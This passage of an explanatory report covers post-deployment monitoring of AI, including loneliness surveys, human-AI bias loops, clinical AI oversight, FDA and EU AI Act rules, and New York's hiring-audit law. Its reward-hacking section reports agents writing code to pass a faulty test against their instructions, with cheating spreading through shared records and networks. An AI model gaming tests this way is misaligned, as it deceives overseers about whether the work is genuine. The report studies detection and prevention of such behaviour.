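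A single survey can't detect a cumulative effect. Suppose people who use AI for companionship score 60 on a loneliness scale and everyone else scores 50. The survey would show the same scores whether the users started at 60 and the AI had no effect, rose from 50 because of the AI, or fell from 70 with its help.

Whether companionship use is associated with more or less loneliness can also depend on which people are compared. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than others, but among those users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. The researchers say they cannot draw conclusions about cause from this design. Such surveys can still show how common companionship use is and which groups to follow over time.

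### Biases that people learn from AI

An AI system can also change how people judge things for themselves. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder.

| Who judged | Share judged "more sad" |
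|---|---|
| 50 people working alone | 53% |
| An AI trained on their answers | 65% |
| New participants, first 50 sets with the AI | 51% |
| New participants, last 50 of 300 sets with the AI | 61% |

The new participants answered each set before they saw the AI's answer, so the last row reflects a change in their judgement rather than copying. When people learned from other people instead, the bias didn't grow.

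The AI exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. If answers are random except that 53% of them are "sad", a model will be right most often by always saying "sad". Glickman and Sharot trained a model on labels like these and got this result. When they used accurate labels with the same three-point bias, the model's bias stayed at three points. Cleaner training data can therefore prevent much of this growth in bias before release.

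The bias grew from about 3 points in the first group of people to 11 in the last. The researchers did not train another AI on the more biased answers, so nobody knows whether a second cycle would have increased the bias further. They also don't know how long the effect lasts. The participants saw the AI's answers but not the correct ones, whereas people at work sometimes discover their mistakes. The same process can also make people more accurate. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

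The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, which showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, people chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%.

Asking users whether an AI has influenced them is a poor way to monitor its influence, because participants in the dots task underestimated the biased algorithm's effect on them. A hospital could instead have its radiologists read a few scans with known diagnoses every month without AI assistance, and track whether their errors start to resemble the AI's.

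### The privacy cost of following people

Tracking changes in people can require very personal records. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and their comfort was high even with the cold versions of the AI. A company that infers from someone's messages that they are becoming isolated also creates new sensitive information about them, which it could use to sell them something.

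A chatbot company can track cumulative effects by following a sample of users, much as a lender can keep group labels for a sample of borrowers. It could pay volunteers to fill in a questionnaire every month and never read their messages. Companies often store conversations already, but a user who lets a chatbot remember past conversations has not agreed to a study of their mental health. To reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness between two versions of a chatbot, the company would need about 1,600 people per version.

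The most dependent users may not volunteer for a study, and participants who are doing badly may drop out. For users outside the study, a company could keep only totals, such as how many people chat for more than three hours a day. A rise in that number wouldn't prove harm, but it would be a reason to recruit more heavy users for the study. This approach leaves gaps, particularly in rare crises, when the company may have to examine individual conversations to help someone in danger.

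### Cheating that spreads between agents

Monitoring AI agents raises fewer privacy problems, unless they handle customers' data. Researchers can also run experiments on whole populations of agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The agents had instructions not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents that passed the faulty test by writing code just for it had cheated, a behaviour called reward hacking.

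In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The figures below come from several experiments, so comparisons between rows are approximate.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| An empty record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
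| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |

Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection. The AI reviewer's rejections probably helped, since 34% is far below 94%, but 34% is still about five times the rate for agents working alone. A likely reason is that an accepted cheat gives other agents apparent permission and a working method. Rejecting it removes the permission, but other agents can still copy the code from the record.

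Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. In each network, one agent was set up to cheat every time and 64 to be honest. Among the rest, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

The arrangement of a network limits how long a monitor can take to respond. If neighbours are mostly linked to one another, as in half of Vaid's designs, cheating that spreads only between neighbours can reach at most 6 agents after one round, 18 after two and 36 after three. If the links are random, the limits are 6, 36 and 186. A monitor that takes three rounds to detect cheating might therefore raise its alarm after most of a random network has been exposed. In the experiment, cheating spread only somewhat further in random networks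 (34% against 26%), and 12 networks are too few to be confident of that difference.

Early correction needs to hide the cheat from other agents as well as mark it wrong. Vaid recommends that work pass hidden tests before it gets the "accepted" label, and a system could also keep new work out of the shared record until it passes them. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat stops the spread. Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already labelled "accepted" in the record.

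Replacing exposed agents may help too. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had seen an empty record. Restarting removed most of the effect because it came mainly from the conversation. The effect could last longer if accepted cheats became training data for the next model.

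Which model developers choose before release also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. Developers can at least test agents with other agents' graded work in view, since most of this cheating would not appear in tests of single agents. They also need to try many tasks, because none of the 3,055 agents cheated when Vaid's networks moved on to a second problem.

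## Who must keep watch, and what the law requires

No single organisation sees everything it would need to run the monitors described so far. In medicine, for example, a company usually builds the model, a hospital uses it, and patients live with the results.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training data and its test results | What happened to patients afterwards |
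| Hospital | Its own cases, staff and outcomes | How the model works, and whether other hospitals have the same problem |
| Patient | Their own health | Whether a model played a part, and how other patients fared |
| Outside auditor | The records it receives | Anything the developer or hospital leaves out |

Suppose a score that warns of sepsis used to miss 10% of cases and now misses 15%. A doctor who treats 40 sepsis patients a year will see about six misses instead of four, but even at the old rate, chance would produce six or more in about one year in five. Across 100 such doctors, misses rise from 400 to 600, which is far too many to be chance. Counting them requires someone to match the scores with later diagnoses. The developer may have the scores without the diagnoses, each hospital has only its own patients, and a patient who got antibiotics late may never learn that there was a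 score.

Outsiders have found serious problems when they could make this match. In 2021, Wong and colleagues checked the Epic Sepsis Model, already in use at hundreds of US hospitals, against records from the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because it predicted the cost of care, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

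In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) discusses both systems as examples of an "accountability vacuum". The term means that responsibility for tasks such as monitoring and correction is often unclear or exists only on paper, even though laws may apply. The American Medical Association has proposed separate duties for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

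### What hospitals do after launch

Published evidence suggests that many hospitals do little to oversee clinical AI once it is in use. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. The sample is small, and some of the hospitals may have had oversight that the researchers didn't report. Evans (2026) found a similar gap in official advice. None of the 32 frameworks examined for developing and evaluating clinical decision support software suggested involving healthcare professionals in surveillance after release. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated.

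Continuous oversight of a clinical AI system is possible. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a continuous programme for overseeing an AI agent built into a hospital's electronic records. The programme combines controlled experiments, clinicians' feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking. The researchers say that working examples like theirs are rare, although an earlier review found 35 governance frameworks.

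Having a clinician look at each result isn't the same as monitoring. Marcus Schabacker heads ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he gives the example of a clinician reviewing an X-ray that AI has already interpreted. A quick glance would satisfy a rule that requires human review, but the hospital would not know how often reviewers catch serious errors. It could find out by running a practice session that mixes in old scans the AI is known to have misread. If reviewers caught 30 of 40 errors, the hospital could estimate their catch rate at 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

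Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide before launch who has the authority to act. Overriding one result, suspending a tool across a ward and putting it back into use are different decisions, and without this planning, staff may find during an alarm at night that nobody on duty can suspend the tool.

### How the FDA handles models that change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI tools. Its frameworks were built for static devices, according to *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025). The agency's main adaptation for models that change is the predetermined change control plan. In this plan, a manufacturer specifies certain modifications in advance and how it will develop, validate and introduce them, as *From scanner to scalpel* explains. Under FDA guidance, the plan should also include an assessment of the changes' benefits and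 risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

Such a plan makes correction faster, but a badly written one could let a harm build up. Suppose a plan allows any update that lowers detection by no more than one percentage point in each patient group, compared with the previous version. Eight such updates could lower detection in one group from 90% to 82%. The plan should therefore also require a comparison of every update with the original version. The test records also need to show who received treatment, since treatment can hide a model's mistakes. A change control plan covers only changes that the manufacturer makes, not changes in the patients a hospital admits.

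On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect and respond to changes over time (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed unpublished work, but the proportion would still be small even if it missed a great deal.

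The FDA has since given ECRI a contract to monitor AI devices in real use, announced on December 3, 2026 (ECRI, 2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will form an advisory group of US hospitals, analyse more than 12 months of post-deployment data, and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027, so results are some way off. Yesil calls the project a nationwide surveillance system, while Schabacker said more modestly in November that ECRI would help develop a way to evaluate devices. Neither mentions a power to make hospitals or manufacturers act on ECRI's findings.

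### The dispute over new monitoring rules

Respondents to the FDA's request disagree about who should do this work. Manufacturers' groups want no new framework. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, they argue that quality rules already require every manufacturer to collect feedback, handle complaints, deal with faulty products and make improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already analyse device logs.

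This argument is good for faults that a user can recognise but weaker for gradual ones, because people complain only about problems they notice. The doctor in the sepsis example had no reason to complain about two extra misses in a year. Device logs would help only if they were linked to diagnoses.

Hospitals want monitoring to match the risk, from occasional retesting to continuous surveillance. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that vendors must be responsible for the tools they sell, since hospitals often can't see how those tools work. It proposes standards with performance measures, thresholds for further investigation and a duty to inform users. The association also wants to keep the exemption for software that only supports a clinician's decision. That exemption would leave a gap, because a score can influence thousands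 of decisions even though a clinician formally makes each one. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, spread without FDA clearance.

A third proposal, Coleman and Pencina's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), would add AI-specific checks only for devices whose outputs can vary for identical inputs and could cause meaningful harm. They note that the FDA has acknowledged it lacks the resources to expand surveillance much. Some of these devices would undergo their original tests again, at intervals that lengthen as long as results stay stable. For others, hospitals would log errors and outcomes during use and send summaries to a shared registry, without exchanging patients' records.

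The registry is the most useful part for cumulative harm, because it would let someone count the 600 misses. The choice of devices is more doubtful, because a fixed model always gives the same answers to the same test data and would pass every repeat of its original test even if its patients had changed completely. The models in the veterans' surgery study were fixed, and the gaps between groups still changed over the years. Coleman and Pencina do allow extra tests on a hospital's own data, which are the tests that matter for this kind of harm.

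None of the three groups has settled when a reading should lead to action. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists this among the main questions for future research. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA aims to finalise its guidance on AI devices over the coming year.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires continued monitoring of high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers, rank job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. The Act divides this duty between providers, usually the developers, and deployers, who use the systems in their own work.

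| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and review them regularly using data from actual use |
| 15 | Provider | If a system keeps learning after release, reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, and deal with any feedback loops that remain |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious enough risk |
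| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

Article 15 is unusual for a law in naming feedback loops, but its clause covers only systems that "keep learning". The lender in the Blue and Green example never retrained its model, yet its loans still widened the gap in credit scores. The provider of a system like that would have to deal with the loop under the general duty in Article 9, which covers risks that a provider can reasonably foresee.

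The division of duties between provider and deployer creates a second weak point. The deployer monitors what the instructions specify, and the provider depends largely on deployers for data. If the instructions for a lending model cover only approval rates, neither side may notice that one group has stopped applying. Deployers generally have to keep a system's automatic logs for only six months. An employer that deleted the logs at that point could not find out how the people its system favoured were doing after a year in the job.

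Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as credit and hiring, and by 12 months, to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Separate EU law already requires monitoring of medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives private companies some reason to leave an old model unchanged, even if it needs correcting.

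### A yearly audit and a continuous monitor

New York City took a simpler approach to hiring software. Since 2023, Local Law 144 has let employers use certain automated tools only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year and a summary of the audit has been published. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but the law doesn't limit how far those rates can differ.

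Suppose a tool selects 20% of men all year. It also selects 20% of women until the end of June, but only 14% from July. If equal numbers apply each month, an audit of the full year will show a rate of 17% for women, or 0.85 times the rate for men. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the tool would look acceptable even though its ratio since July is 0.7. A betting test that started in July with a well-chosen stake would raise an alarm after about 470 pairs of applicants. An employer with 500 applicants of each sex a month would reach that number in less than a month.

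Compliance appears to have been poor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The responsible department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

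A yearly audit has an advantage over most continuous monitoring because an outsider does it and the public can read the result. An employer that runs its own monitor can ignore an alarm without anyone knowing. The two would work well together if the auditor checked which alarms the monitor had raised, what the employer did about them and whether anyone had changed its alarm limits.

### Why gradual harms rarely become incidents

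Incident reports work well for events that someone can recognise, such as a note-taking tool recording the wrong drug. They can also reveal faults too rare for any one hospital to see twice. ECRI has extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and it investigates each report. Utah's pilot also relies partly on incident reports.

Many errors are hard to recognise. ECRI asked 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Thirty-one percent had, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and specialised to give a national rate, but if a third of safety staff can't tell whether they have seen an error, reports will miss many errors.

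A gradual harm may involve no individual error. When a lender's approval rates for different groups drift apart, each rejection can look reasonable, and the harm can't be traced to a particular day. Reports also don't show how often a tool is used, so thirty reports about one tool might mean that it is dangerous, that many hospitals use it, or that its users are diligent about reporting problems.

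Reporting forms can make this worse. The American Hospital Association points out that the FDA's reporting tool has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but none for a model whose patients no longer resemble its training data. The association suggests adding fields for this and for the algorithm's stability. A regulator could go further and make monitoring alarms reportable even when nobody has identified an injured person.

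Companies may also prefer not to report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York State's RAISE Act, which covers the largest AI models, gives some of those involved an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file, documenting conflicts of interest and agreeing on standards for what a report should contain. Requiring companies to report every alarm could strengthen that incentive, since a company with no monitor would have no alarms to report, so the law must require monitoring first.

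### What monitoring costs

Suppose a hospital has 40 AI tools and tracks five measures for each. If every monitor behaved like the CUSUM example with a limit of 300, each would raise a false alarm about every 18 months, and the hospital would get around 130 false alarms a year. Investigating them at ten hours each would take up most of one full-time job. With a limit of 3,000, the hospital would get about 13 a year. Hospitals that can't afford the staff should raise their limits or track fewer measures rather than leave alarms unread.

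Clinicians also have to deal with alarms. Only about one in eight patients whom the Epic Sepsis Model flagged in Michigan had sepsis, and doctors who see so many false warnings may pay little attention to later ones.

The review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* gives an example of how many patients a model must misclassify before anyone can detect that it has got worse. Using CUSUM with a limit of 300, the model misclassifies about 22 patients before the decline is detected, compared with the 11 it would have misclassified anyway. A hospital that scores two patients a day rather than 20 would need nearly eight weeks to detect the decline.

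Small hospitals have less data as well as fewer staff. The American Hospital Association says that many rural hospitals and others with few resources have not deployed AI tools because they lack people to oversee them. Pooling results helps when every hospital has the same problem. But if ten small hospitals share a monitor and the error rate doubles from 10% to 20% at only one of them, the pooled rate rises only to 11%, which is much harder to detect. The registry should also test each hospital separately, even though those tests will be slow.

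Developers can spread the cost of monitoring over all their customers, which is the best practical reason to give them most of the work. But they lose money when they find a fault, so someone else needs access to the results. Small developers also have fewer customers to share the cost. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that regulation over a product's whole life is raising barriers to entry and concentrating the market for healthcare AI. If that leaves most hospitals with the same few models, one unnoticed fault will affect more patients. Public funding for shared registries and test data would reduce the cost for small developers and hospitals while still protecting their patients.
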